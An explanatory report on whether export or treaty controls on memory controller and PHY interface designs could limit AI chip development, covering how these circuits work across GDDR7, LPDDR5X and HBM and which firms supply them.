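# Controlling memory controller and PHY designs as a way to limit AI chips

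## What memory interface designs are and why controlling them is proposed

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning. It stores very little itself, so the model it runs and most of the numbers it works on are kept in separate memory chips. Data moves between the processor and memory through two circuits on the processor, a memory controller and a physical layer (PHY). The designs of these two circuits together make up the memory interface design. Some chip companies design the circuits themselves, but many others license a finished design from a specialist, receive it as a set of computer files, and build it into their own chip.

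Governments already restrict sales of finished AI chips and the machines that make them, and since December 2024 the United States has restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fastest kind. A control on interface designs would apply earlier, while chips are still being designed. Suppliers would need permission before sharing design files, and a company that could neither license a design nor create its own would have a processor without fast access to its memory. The control could be a national export rule or a clause in a treaty limiting AI development, and it could replace or reinforce restrictions on memory chips.

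### From design to data center

Most companies that design AI chips are "fabless", meaning that they pay a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture their chips. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes design teams of hundreds of engineers working for several years, and gives a projected cost of $725 million for one design on a 2-nanometre process.

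Engineers start from a specification, divide the chip into blocks and describe what each block does in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that code into logic gates, places the gates on the silicon and routes the metal wires between them. It also checks the design for errors before manufacturing. The foundry supplies a library of components that its process can make, so the layout has to fit that foundry's process.

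Designers rarely create a whole chip from scratch. They fill much of it with intellectual property (IP) blocks, which are reusable circuit designs. According to Reinsch and Junusova, these blocks make up more than half of a modern system-on-chip and sometimes 80%, and memory controllers are a standard example. Some blocks come from outside vendors and others from the company's own earlier work. This difference matters for controls because a rule about licences would not affect a company that reuses its own interface.

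When the layout is complete, the company sends it to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry prints the design onto silicon wafers, and a packaging plant mounts the chips cut from them. HBM goes in the same package as the processor, right beside it. The other two relevant families of memory, GDDR (made for graphics cards) and LPDDR (made for phones and other low-power devices), usually sit in separate packages nearby. Server assembly, networking and the data center come last in the sequence that *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) traces for the whole industry.

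The interface design must be included in a processor before tape-out and cannot be added later, so a control on these designs can affect only chips that have not yet reached tape-out. Memory chips are added near the end of the process, and every processor needs its own set. A control on memory therefore has to work on each shipment for as long as the processor stays in production.

### The two circuits, and what the standards leave out

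The memory controller is the digital circuit that turns the processor's requests for data into timed commands to the memory chips. It chooses the order in which to serve the requests and constantly refreshes the memory, because DRAM (the type of memory that includes GDDR, LPDDR and HBM) otherwise loses its contents.

The PHY is the largely analogue circuit that sends and receives the electrical signals between processor and memory. In fast versions of GDDR7, the current generation of graphics card memory, each data wire carries around 30 billion bits a second, and the PHY must read each bit at the right instant and voltage.

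Suppliers deliver IP blocks in two forms. Soft IP, the usual form for controllers, is hardware description code that the customer can adapt and run through EDA software for whichever foundry it uses. Hard IP, normally the form for the analogue core of a PHY, is a finished layout for one manufacturing process, and moving it to another process means redoing much of the work. A customer can also get the controller and PHY from different suppliers. For example, in the announcement of Rambus's controller for HBM4, the newest HBM generation, as carried by TechPowerUp, a Cadence manager presented Cadence's own PHY as the matching part.

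JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, publishes a specification for each memory family that sets out how a processor must address the memory. It defines the commands and the minimum time between them, the voltages, the pins and the start-up procedure. This common standard lets a processor designer buy the same type of memory from more than one maker. The specification does not include the circuits themselves, which engineers must design. For example, they need a method for ranking competing requests and a transistor layout for a receiver that works at GDDR7 speed on a given foundry's 3-nanometre process. Companies that license an interface design are paying for this work. A control on interface designs would cover this design work, but it could not usefully cover the standards, because every competent design team in the world already has them.

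### Why memory holds AI chips back

Processor speeds have risen much faster than memory speeds, a gap that engineers have called the "memory wall" since the 1990s. So AI chips often sit waiting for data. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) compares an AI chip to a factory whose workers stand idle because parts arrive too slowly.

Memory bandwidth can limit how fast a chip runs a language model. The simplest kind of language model uses all of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to produce each token (a word or part of a word). If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, a chip with a memory bandwidth of 3.5 terabytes per second can read them at most 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic units are. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can use each reading of the weights for all of them, but it must also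 fetch separate stored data for each conversation. Bandwidth limits training less, because the chip does more arithmetic with each number it fetches.

Bandwidth is the data rate per pin times the number of data pins, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. HBM gets its high bandwidth from its large number of pins. Its makers stack several layers of DRAM, join them with tiny vertical connections and place the stack close enough to the processor for a very wide connection. A stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, has 1,024 data pins, compared with 32 for a GDDR7 chip. AI Frontiers estimates that HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, and reports that every major AI chip maker uses it, including Huawei.

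That makes HBM an obvious thing to restrict, but an obvious response is to design chips that use other memory. A GDDR7 chip with 32 data pins, each running at 32 gigabits per second, delivers 32 × 32 ÷ 8 = 128 gigabytes per second. Sixteen of them around one processor would provide about 2 terabytes per second, roughly what Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100, a data-center chip from 2020, got from HBM. Such an accelerator would fall well short of today's best, but a rule on HBM would not cover any of its parts. The same is true of an accelerator that uses LPDDR5X, the fast memory in recent phones and laptops.

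A treaty that relied on HBM would have the same gap. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists a large HBM capacity among the features by which inspectors could recognise an AI chip, and suggests HBM production as one of the first things to monitor. An accelerator with GDDR would lack that feature and avoid that monitoring. It would be less constrained but not exempt, because the draft also has inspectors look for specialised matrix-multiplication circuits and monitor the fabrication of processors themselves.

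### The case for moving the control to the design

GDDR7 and LPDDR5X chips are harder to restrict than HBM because of who buys them. HBM has hardly any customers outside AI. Four designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took 92% of the world's supply in 2025, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI cited by The Wire China. Other DRAM goes into billions of phones, televisions, laptops and cars, and a licensing officer cannot tell which of them a shipment of LPDDR5X will end up in.

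The rest of the DRAM market is no longer separate from AI either. *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites estimates by the market researcher Counterpoint that in the third quarter of 2026, revenue from DDR, the standard memory of computers and servers, rose 500% from a year earlier and revenue from LPDDR nearly 400%, while HBM revenue only about doubled. Most of the growth came from higher prices, which rose in large part because of demand from AI servers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks carry 1.5 terabytes of DRAM for each central processor, on top of the HBM. Phones and AI data centers now use the same kinds of chip in bulk, so a restriction on those chips would affect both.

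Interface designs look easier to control than memory itself. Few companies license interfaces at these speeds (including Cadence, Synopsys and, for controllers only, Rambus), and one licence can cover millions of processors, so a regulator would have far fewer transactions to examine. Unlike a memory distributor, a PHY supplier must know the foundry and process to deliver its design, and it will often have a fair idea of what the chip is for. A government could therefore ask a handful of firms whether a planned chip is an AI accelerator before it is made.

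Controlling interface designs instead of memory requires fewer decisions, but it does not by itself separate AI chips from other chips. Phone processors also need LPDDR5X interfaces, and gaming cards need GDDR7 interfaces, so someone still has to judge the customer and the chip. This problem mostly disappears for HBM, but HBM itself is already controlled, so a control on its interface designs would be a second control with the same purpose.

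No published proposal seems to develop this idea in detail. The closest measures apply at earlier or later stages. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on manufacturing equipment and materials, and inspections to ensure that factories produce only authorised chip designs. These inspections would check the whole chip at the foundry, after the designer has obtained every block in it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would track each AI chip from fabrication to its installation in a supervised data center. US export rules cover some chip design software. Controlling interface designs therefore has no official text or record in practice, and it needs to be justified against measures that have at least one of these.

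### Three tests for a chokepoint

A control on one input works only if its targets cannot get that input from other suppliers, cannot soon make it themselves and cannot evade the control undetected. Memory chips are a good benchmark for all three conditions.

Memory scores very well on the number of suppliers. The table combines TrendForce's DRAM revenue shares, as reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), with HBM shares from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The DRAM figure for CXMT, China's leading maker, comes from Counterpoint, as reported by 凤凰网.

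| Maker | DRAM, third quarter of 2026 | HBM, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung (South Korea) | 37.8% | 33% |
| SK hynix (South Korea) | 28.7% | 50% |
| Micron (United States) | 20.6% | 18% |
| CXMT (China) | 9% | not listed |

Three companies thus hold 87% of DRAM and, within rounding, all the HBM that Counterpoint counts. Proposals for AI treaties rely heavily on numbers like these. *How to Catch a GPU* bases its case for monitoring production on the three HBM makers, on ASML as the only builder of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and on the foundry TSMC. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that fewer than 20 factories would need monitoring. We can infer little about memory interfaces from the broader market for design IP. Reinsch and Junusova give British and American firms more than 90% of that market in 2019, but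 the largest share belongs to Arm, which is known for processor cores.

Substitution is slower for HBM than for DRAM in general. CXMT's share of DRAM revenue has nearly doubled in a year, from 5%. In HBM, according to AI Frontiers, the company was still making the second generation in February 2026, comparable to South Korean products from 2016, and the third generation it was developing was three to four years behind the leaders. Even so, AI Frontiers' best guess was that Chinese makers could supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. To be as useful as the HBM control, a control on interface designs would have to cause a similar delay, but developing substitute designs takes a team of engineers with EDA software, while producing substitute HBM requires building a factory.

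Memory and interface designs differ most in how easily buyers can evade controls on them. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million Samsung stacks before the HBM control took effect, and several Taiwanese firms then reportedly shipped more by attaching HBM loosely to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove it. But these were physical goods in large numbers, and they left traces. When the Taiwanese firms' revenues fell back to normal, analysts concluded that this route had closed. An interface design is a set of files, so a customer needs only one copy, can move it across a border without a customs declaration, and can keep using it after the supplier cuts them off. Something similar has already happened with EDA software. Reinsch and Junusova report that after the United States restricted certain tools in August 2022, many customers in China who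 had already downloaded the programs could keep using them and lost only the updates and technical support.

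## How a memory controller and PHY work

When an AI chip needs some of a model's weights, its request passes through the memory controller and the PHY to a memory chip, and the data returns through the PHY. The controller is digital logic, which engineers can test thoroughly on a computer before they make the chip. The PHY also depends on how voltages behave in real wires, which simulations predict less reliably. This difference affects how hard each part is to design and how a government could control it. The steps below describe a read from GDDR7 and the differences in other memories.

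### Inside the memory controller

A DRAM chip stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors form rows and columns within blocks called banks, which can work independently. The processor cannot read a capacitor directly, so the memory controller first sends an "activate" command, which connects a whole row to a line of amplifiers (Songara, Kanellopoulos et al., *Terracotta*, 2026). The amplifiers detect the faint charge in each capacitor and restore it to full strength. The row is now open, and a "read" command selects the columns that hold the requested data. Before the controller can open another row in the same bank, it must close this one with a "precharge" command.

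The JEDEC specification sets a minimum time for each step. For example, the amplifiers need time to settle before the controller can send a read. The specification gives many of these times in nanoseconds, but the controller counts clock cycles, so engineers multiply the time by the clock frequency and round up. At 1.25 billion cycles per second, a delay of 15 nanoseconds is 18.75 cycles, so the controller has to wait for 19. If it waited for only 18, it might read the row too early and get wrong data.

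When a request arrives, the controller converts its address into a bank, row and column and adds the request to a queue. It often serves requests out of order, because finishing all the reads from an open row before closing it saves time. Opening and closing a row can each take as long as the read itself, according to *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024). Suppose that each of these three steps takes one unit of time, and that three read requests arrive for the same bank, the first and third for row 5 and the second for row 9. In order of arrival, they take eight units, because the controller has to close row 9 and reopen row 5 for the third request. If it serves the third request before the second, all three take six.

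Controllers usually serve requests for open rows first, and otherwise the oldest request. This rule alone could delay the request for row 9 indefinitely if new requests for row 5 kept arriving, so controllers also raise the priority of requests that have waited a long time. They also keep many banks busy at once, so that one bank can deliver data while another opens a row. This takes a lot of bookkeeping. According to *RoMe* (Nam, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a conventional HBM controller tracks which of seven states each bank is in, and an HBM4 stack has 32 separate channels, each with its own banks.

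The controller also has to fit in refreshes, because charge leaks out of the capacitors. A bank cannot serve requests during a refresh, but the controller can postpone the refresh briefly or group several together. GDDR7 reduces the delay further by accepting two commands at once, which lets the controller refresh one bank while it reads from another (Shilov, 2023, *Cadence Delivers Technical Details on GDDR7*).

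Errors can arise in the stored data or on the wires. GDDR7 chips themselves correct some errors in stored data. To detect errors on the wires, each of a chip's four channels has two error-checking bits in addition to eight data bits, according to Ferro and Kamath's *GDDR Memory for High-Performance AI Inference*, a joint presentation by Cadence and Rambus from August 2025. The memory chip also checks the commands it receives and blocks any that arrive damaged. A controller can add more protection by storing its own check bits alongside the data.

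All of this is digital logic, and the difficulty comes from the number of rules and the ways they can combine. In *Automated Pre-Silicon Verification of DDR5 and LPDDR5/6 Memory Controllers* (2026), Patel and Majumder, two engineers at Google, count about 150 timing values for LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X that change with the clock frequency. Engineers can test a controller without manufacturing a chip, by connecting the controller's code to a simulated memory chip, but a single wrong value can take days to debug. On the Google project, preparing these tests for one new memory speed took five or six days by hand, and less than five minutes once Patel and Majumder had automated it.

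Ashwin Matta of the chip design company Arm also argued in *It's (Mostly) in the PHY* (2015) that good design and testing leave little risk of serious controller bugs that only a finished chip would reveal, and that it is mainly the PHY that needs to be proven in silicon. Arm was building controllers at the time and relied on partners for PHYs, so this argument suited its business. But the fastest memory then ran at a fraction of GDDR7's speed, and higher speeds have made the PHY harder to get right.

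A controller that serves only language models could be simpler than a general one. These models read their weights in long, continuous stretches, often several megabytes at a time, which a conventional controller splits into 32-byte reads. Nam and colleagues propose a version of HBM that delivers whole rows instead. Its controller would need only three bank states and would track only five banks at a time, and the pins it saved could raise bandwidth by 12.5%. This design would not work with the HBM on sale today, because the memory's interface would also have to change. But even with standard memory, long continuous reads are easier to schedule than the scattered reads of ordinary programs. A company that had to design its own controller for an AI chip could therefore probably accept a cruder scheduler than a maker of general-purpose processors could.

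### The boundary between controller and PHY

The controller sends its commands to the PHY over connections inside the processor. An industry specification, the DDR PHY Interface (DFI), defines the signals on these connections and their timing. It also lets the PHY run at two or four times the controller's clock speed. DFI is useful because different engineers, often at different companies, usually design the digital controller and the largely analogue PHY. Synopsys' *Mastering DDR-PHY Interoperability via DFI* (2016) points out that a team designing both halves together does not need it.

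DFI has gradually moved link training from the controller to the PHY. Link training is the automatic adjustment of signal timing and voltage when the interface starts up, and is unrelated to training an AI model. Under older versions of DFI, the controller had to send test reads and writes while the PHY looked for the right settings. Matta recalls that the specification was incomplete or ambiguous about which side did what, which made it hard to combine a controller and PHY from different suppliers. In version 5.0, the DFI Group (2018) gave the whole job to the PHY. A PHY supplier now provides the training method along with the circuit, and the controller's designer needs to know much less about how the PHY works.

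This makes it harder to write a control on interface designs. When the DFI Group released version 5.0, a Cadence manager said that customers could combine PHYs and controllers from Cadence, their own engineers or a third party. If a government controlled only PHYs, a company could still license a controller and have its own engineers design only the PHY. However, in *HBM3 PHY & Controller*, SkyeChip describes a PHY that uses a modified version of DFI, so another supplier's controller might need some adapting to work with it.

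### Inside the PHY

The PHY has to run far faster than the controller. In the Cadence and Rambus design, the controller's clock runs at 1.25 gigahertz when each data pin carries 40 gigabits per second, so each pin carries 32 bits per controller cycle. For one eight-pin channel, the controller and PHY exchange 8 × 32 = 256 bits per cycle. When the processor writes to memory, a circuit called a serialiser turns these 256 parallel bits into eight fast streams. During a read, a deserialiser does the reverse.

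A serialiser has simple logic but is difficult to time. A circuit called a phase-locked loop produces the fast clock by multiplying the frequency of a slower one. The fast clock's ticks are never perfectly evenly spaced, and at GDDR7 speeds an error of a few trillionths of a second takes up a noticeable part of the time for each signal. The size of the error depends on temperature, noise in the power supply and variation in the transistors the foundry makes. This is analogue behaviour, and designers confirm it by measuring a test chip.

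A driver then sends the command along the wires as a series of voltages. The driver's impedance, meaning its resistance to a changing current, has to match the wire's, or part of the signal reflects back and disturbs the signals that follow. Temperature, supply voltage and small manufacturing differences all affect the match, so the PHY measures and corrects it, which is called impedance calibration. When dozens of drivers switch at once, the sudden demand for current disturbs the supply voltage, which in turn disturbs the signals on every line. Engineers simulate these effects in detail, but the result depends on the chip, its package and the circuit board together, so a PHY that worked in simulation can still fail on a real board.

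The memory chip opens the row and sends the data back using its own drivers. The wires weaken the high-frequency parts of the signal most, which blurs its sharp edges, so each symbol (one voltage held for a fixed time) spills into the next. Circuits called equalisers counteract this inter-symbol interference.

One common type, the decision feedback equaliser, stores the last few symbols the receiver has read, works out how much of each remains in the present voltage and subtracts it. Innosilicon, which sells GDDR7 interface designs, says in *Breaking the Memory Bandwidth Boundary. GDDR7 IP Design Challenges & Solutions* (2025) that this typically takes three to five past symbols for two-level signals and five to seven for GDDR7's three-level signals. The sender can also help by weakening the slow-changing parts of the signal so that the edges stand out, but this makes the whole signal smaller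 and can increase crosstalk, the interference between neighbouring wires. The best setting is different for each board, so the PHY has to find it after assembly.

### Three voltage levels instead of two

Most memory uses two voltage levels, one for 0 and one for 1, so each symbol carries one bit. According to Rambus (2024), GDDR6 reached the practical limit of this method at 24 gigabits per second per pin. GDDR7 exceeds that limit by using PAM3, or three-level pulse amplitude modulation, with levels usually written −1, 0 and +1.

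Two PAM3 symbols with three possible levels each have 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, which is enough to carry three bits, since three bits have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible values. *Low-Power Encoding for PAM-3 DRAM Bus* (Nam, 2024) uses a mapping in which the bits 000 become −1, −1 and the bits 111 become +1, +1. Each symbol carries 1.5 bits on average, so a pin sends 50% more data than it would with two levels at the same symbol rate. At 32 gigabits per second, a GDDR7 pin sends about 21.3 billion symbols per second, and each lasts 46.9 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). With two levels, each symbol would last only 31.3 picoseconds at the same data rate.

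PAM3 allows this extra time but makes the voltage steps smaller. Adding a third level in the middle of the same voltage range halves the distance between neighbouring levels, so half as much noise can turn one level into another. Innosilicon gives ideal levels of 0.675 and 1.35 volts for GDDR6, and of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 volts for GDDR7. The step shrinks by more than half, from 0.675 to 0.3 volts, because GDDR7 also uses a smaller voltage range. If the threshold is halfway between two levels, noise of about 0.34 volts causes an error in GDDR6, compared with 0.15 volts in GDDR7.

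The receiver also needs two thresholds instead of one, and both have to stay accurate as the chip heats up. Innosilicon's design adjusts its reference voltage in steps of less than 2.4 millivolts. *Demystifying PAM Signaling* (Lade, 2025) explains why the receiver also has less time to safely read each symbol. A jump from −1 to +1 and a jump from −1 to 0 change the voltage at different rates, so they cross a threshold at slightly different moments.

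In its GDDR7 announcement, carried by TechPowerUp (2024), JEDEC nevertheless credits PAM3 with a better signal-to-noise ratio at high frequencies. Both statements can be true because PAM3 needs a third fewer symbols per second for the same data rate, and wires weaken slower signals less. At 24 gigabits per second and above, the lower signal loss on the wire can outweigh the disadvantage of smaller voltage steps. At lower speeds it does not, and GDDR7 can switch back to two levels, which also saves power. Four levels would carry two bits per symbol but leave only a third of the voltage range between neighbouring levels, a loss of 9.5 decibels according to Intel's *Challenges in Analyzing PAM4 Signals*. The same calculation gives a loss of about 6 decibels for three levels.

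### Link training

Each time it starts, the PHY tests different settings to find exactly when a receiver should read each symbol. Designers cannot calculate this timing in advance because the wires differ slightly in length and every chip and board is a little different.

To train a read, the memory chip sends a pattern that the PHY can also generate. The PHY compares the two and counts the errors. It repeats this test, shifting the reading moment slightly each time, until it has found the full range of moments that give no errors, then picks a point near the middle. It does the same for the threshold voltages, and repeats the search for every data line. Engineers call the error-free region the "eye", after its shape on an oscilloscope. The eye moves as the temperature and supply voltage change, so designs such as Innosilicon's repeat the training from time to time while the chip is running.

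Training is partly a software problem. *Enhanced LPDDR4X PHY in 12 nm FinFET* (Feldmann, Lappas et al., 2025) describes a PHY from the University of Kaiserslautern-Landau for LPDDR4X, an older generation of phone memory. A small processor inside the PHY runs the training program and can control every command, address and data signal directly. Engineers can check such a program in simulation, which Patel and Majumder regard as the main bottleneck in testing the digital side of an interface. But simulation doesn't test the program on real wires. If the real eye is too small, no setting will work well, and the engineers have to change the circuit, the package or the board. Feldmann's team sent its PHY to the foundry in November 2023, and the paper leaves measurements of the finished chip to later publications.

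A licensed PHY comes with knowledge of how to configure its many settings. Patel and Majumder estimate from experience that an LPDDR5 or LPDDR5X PHY has more than 1,500 registers for start-up and training. A company that obtained the circuit without the training program, or without advice on how to use it, would have to work out the values for many of these registers itself.

### The four memories compared

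GDDR7 and LPDDR5X chips usually connect to the processor through an ordinary circuit board, over a limited number of wires. HBM connects through a silicon interposer, a thin slice of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board, so it can have thousands of short connections and run each one more slowly. The HBM4 figures in the table come from the JEDEC standard, as reported by Business Wire.

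| | GDDR7 | LPDDR5X | HBM3E | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Three levels, or two at lower speeds | Two levels | Two levels | Two levels |
| Data rate per pin | 32 to 36 Gbps (the standard allows 48) | 8.5 to 9.6 Gbps | Up to about 9.6 Gbps | 8 Gbps |
| Data width | 32 pins per chip | 16-bit channels, often 32 or 64 pins per package | 1,024 pins per stack | 2,048 pins per stack |
| Bandwidth | 128 to 144 GB/s per chip | 34 to 38 GB/s per 32 pins | About 1.2 TB/s per stack | About 2 TB/s per stack |
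| Packaging | Circuit board | Circuit board, or on top of the processor | Interposer in the processor's package | Interposer in the processor's package |
| Main source of error | Small voltage steps and inter-symbol interference | Many lines switching at once at low voltage | Crosstalk between closely packed wires | Crosstalk and supply noise, with twice as many data wires |

GDDR7 has by far the fastest pins, so its PHY is probably the hardest of the four to design as a circuit. An HBM PHY is easier per pin, but the designer has to fit over a thousand matching connections into a small area and work with a packaging company to join the processor and memory. LPDDR5X is the least demanding to package, and its pins run at less than a third of GDDR7's speed. A control on interface designs would therefore probably slow a company's GDDR7 plans more than its LPDDR5X plans.

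### Three ways to reach 500 GB/s

Ferro and Kamath's presentation shows how these differences affect a design decision, using the example of a chip that runs AI models and needs about 500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

| Memory | Calculation | Bandwidth | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GDDR7 chips | 4 × 32 pins × 32 Gbps ÷ 8 | 512 GB/s | 1 |
| 12 LPDDR5X chips | 12 × 32 pins × 9.6 Gbps ÷ 8 | 461 GB/s | 2 |
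| 1 HBM3 stack | 1,024 pins × 6.4 Gbps ÷ 8 | 819 GB/s | 4 |

The LPDDR5X version falls a little short of the target, and a thirteenth chip would bring it to 499 GB/s. It also takes up more of the processor and the board than GDDR7, because it needs 384 data pins instead of 128, and each pin needs its own contact pad. In Feldmann's PHY, for example, the number of pads determined the total area, and the circuits fitted underneath them.

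The cost figures call for caution because Cadence and Rambus both sell GDDR7 designs, and their estimate predates the sharp rise in memory prices in 2026. But the arithmetic is sound, and it shows that a company that could not get a GDDR7 PHY could reach nearly the same bandwidth by placing more LPDDR5X PHYs around the processor, with a larger chip and board. A control would have to cover all three memory families to prevent this.

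GDDR7 and LPDDR5X can substitute for HBM in modest AI chips, but not in the most powerful ones unless the designer divides the work among many processors. One HBM4 stack provides 2,048 GB/s, as much as 16 GDDR7 chips at 32 gigabits per second per pin or about 54 LPDDR5X chips with 32 pins each. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes a package with eight HBM4 stacks and more than 16 TB/s of bandwidth. Matching it would take 128 GDDR7 chips, far more than could fit close to one processor.

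### Code and layout as objects of control

Cadence and Rambus offer their GDDR7 controller and PHY as one tested subsystem. Rambus supplies the controller as soft IP and adapts the code to the customer's specification. Cadence supplies the PHY as hard IP, in the GDSII file format that foundries use for finished layouts. It has already settled the PHY's internal timing and tested the design in silicon, and it offers versions for advanced processes at several foundries.

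Almost any chip designer could use a copy of the controller code, with any foundry and for later chips too. Once EDA software has turned the code into logic gates, the controller looks much like the rest of the chip. A control on the code would therefore depend almost entirely on stopping the first transfer. A competent team could also write its own controller more easily than it could design its own PHY.

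A PHY layout is less portable. A layout for TSMC's 5-nanometre process is of little direct use to a company that manufactures at the Chinese foundry SMIC. The company's engineers could still learn from it, but they would have to redraw and retest the circuit. The restriction works best against companies that have lost access to the foundry the layout was made for. A company that still uses TSMC could put a leaked TSMC layout straight into its chip, although TSMC would receive the layout and might recognise it.

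PHY customers usually need help after delivery. Cadence provides sample designs for the package and circuit board, advice on signal quality, and support when the customer first switches on its chips. A government can restrict these services separately from the design files, and a company using a leaked copy would not receive them.

A PHY can reach the customer as a mix of layout, hardware code and software. Synopsys' *HBM3 PHY in TSMC (N5, N6, N7)* describes a PHY that combines finished layouts with code for the training circuits. SkyeChip's HBM3 PHY runs its training in firmware, which is software for a small processor inside the PHY. A legal definition that named only the layout would leave out the training code, which the PHY needs to work on a real board.

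### When the controller moves into the memory stack

So far the controller and PHY have been on the processor, and HBM has been a separate product that any processor designer can connect to through the JEDEC standard. Each HBM stack has a base die at the bottom, a chip that links the DRAM layers above it to the processor. In standard HBM, the base die does little more than pass data along and support testing. Memory makers now produce base dies on advanced logic processes, which leaves room for more functions. ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a custom Samsung design that moves the memory controller from the processor to the base die and replaces the usual HBM PHY with a smaller link between the two chips.

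NVIDIA announced a product of this kind, NVHBM, in August 2026. NVIDIA designs the memory controller, the base die and the link to the processor, and memory makers build the stack. The first partner is Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design company. NVIDIA promises up to 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E (the generation after HBM4), 15% lower memory power, and up to 67% less processor area for the PHY and its supporting circuits.

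*The $Trillion Bottleneck* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) points out that outsiders can check only the area figure, because it follows from the smaller number of pins. HBM4E is not yet shipping, and NVIDIA has not published the baseline for its other comparisons. The report also notes that the chip designer Marvell specified the same arrangement in December 2024. The arrangement therefore does not depend on NVIDIA's product, although NVIDIA has a named customer and can sell the surrounding equipment.

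Custom HBM changes who holds the design. With standard HBM, the company that designs the AI chip has to license or create a controller and PHY, so it has the design files. With NVHBM, the controller is inside the memory stack, and the AI chip's designer needs only the circuit for its own end of the link. NVIDIA holds the controller design and shares what is necessary with the memory makers. The foundry may be a separate company from the memory maker. Tom's Hardware reports in *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs* that Micron plans to have TSMC make its custom base dies.

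This has some advantages for a regulator. Fewer companies would handle the controller design, and the finished controller would cross borders only as part of an HBM stack, a physical product whose sale to China the United States already restricts. But a rule that applied to memory controllers and PHYs "on a processor" would not cover such a processor, because it would contain neither. The rule would also have to include the link between the processor and the base die. Chip companies use similar links to join all kinds of chips within a package, so the rule could affect many products unrelated to memory.

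## Who supplies the designs, and from which countries

About a dozen companies license designs for fast memory interfaces, but only a few cover the newest generation of any one memory family. For GDDR7, public product lists show only two PHY suppliers, Cadence in the United States and Innosilicon in China. This could weaken a US export rule, because a Chinese customer refused by Cadence could turn to Innosilicon.

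### What counts as an available design

Suppliers announce designs long before anyone can buy a chip that contains them. A newly announced design may have run only in simulation. After tape-out, the foundry has the design, but nobody has yet tested it on a physical chip. Suppliers call a design "silicon-proven" once they have measured a working test chip, but this proof applies only to the manufacturing process they used. The best evidence that a design works is a customer's chip in production that contains it.

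These differences matter for LPDDR6, the successor to LPDDR5X. JEDEC released the standard in July 2025, and it widens each memory channel from 16 bits to 24, according to HotHardware's *Innosilicon First To Ship LPDDR6 Memory IP At Blistering 14.4Gbps Speeds*. That month, Cadence announced that it had taped out a combined LPDDR6 and LPDDR5X interface running at 14.4 gigabits per second per pin, Business Wire reported. In January 2026, Innosilicon (2026) announced that a leading customer had signed for and received Innosilicon's LPDDR6 design, which has the same top speed.

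Innosilicon delivered design files, and the customer still had to design and manufacture a chip around them. HotHardware expects the delivery to help Chinese companies plan chips for 2027 or 2028. It also shows an oscilloscope trace from Innosilicon, which suggests that a test chip exists. If so, Innosilicon is perhaps half a year behind Cadence, while Chinese HBM makers are three to four years behind the leaders.

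### The American suppliers

Synopsys sells more interface designs than anyone else, but none for GDDR. Its third-quarter product list (Synopsys, 2026) includes LPDDR5X interfaces for six generations of manufacturing process, LPDDR6 interfaces for two, and HBM3E, HBM4 and custom HBM subsystems. Design & Reuse's *LPDDR5X/5/4X PHY IP on TSMC N3P*, an entry in an online catalogue of IP blocks, gives a top speed of 8,533 megabits per second for one of Synopsys's 3-nanometre LPDDR5X interfaces. A designer of GDDR7 accelerators would lose nothing if Synopsys stopped licensing memory interfaces, but might still need its EDA software.

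Cadence supplies designs for all three memory families. Ferro's *Driving Innovation* (2024) describes Cadence's GDDR7 interface as the world's first proven in silicon, at 32 gigabits per second per pin on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Cadence had also proven LPDDR5X at 9.6 gigabits per second. Design & Reuse's *GDDR7 Memory PHY for TSMC N3P* is one of several catalogue entries for the GDDR7 PHY. Others offer it for TSMC's 4-nanometre-class N4P and 5-nanometre-class N5P processes, and for a Samsung process at only 16 gigabits per second. None of these versions is for a Chinese foundry.

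For HBM4, Cadence sells the PHY as a finished layout for TSMC's 3- and 2-nanometre processes, and the controller as code. They run at 12.8 gigabits per second per pin, 60% faster than the HBM4 memory available at their launch in April 2025, according to Business Wire. Cadence also supplies a reference design for the interposer, which it validated on a test chip with a controller, a PHY and real HBM4 memory, according to StorageNewsletter (2025).

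Rambus no longer sells PHYs, though many lists still include it as a supplier of complete interfaces. In July 2023 it agreed to sell Cadence its memory PHY business and its designs for SerDes, the circuits that run fast serial links. Cadence (2023) said the deal would bring it PHY engineering teams in the United States, India and Canada. Rambus kept its controller and security designs. The sale closed on 7 September 2023, and Rambus now refers customers with questions about their PHYs to Cadence.

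Rambus's sale of its PHY business to Cadence left one fewer independent supplier of PHYs, although Rambus still sells controllers for GDDR7 and HBM. The sale also means some of Cadence's expertise is outside the United States, so a rule that covered only files leaving American offices could miss design work done in India or Canada.

### Other suppliers outside China

The clearest public evidence that an interface of the kind companies license is in production comes from Global Unichip Corp. (GUC), a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other companies and has its own HBM controllers and PHYs. GUC (2026) says that its HBM3E interface is already in customers' 3-nanometre products and has run 15% faster than the specification in production. In April 2026 the company demonstrated an HBM4 interface at 12 gigabits per second per pin, also on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, with a partner's memory.

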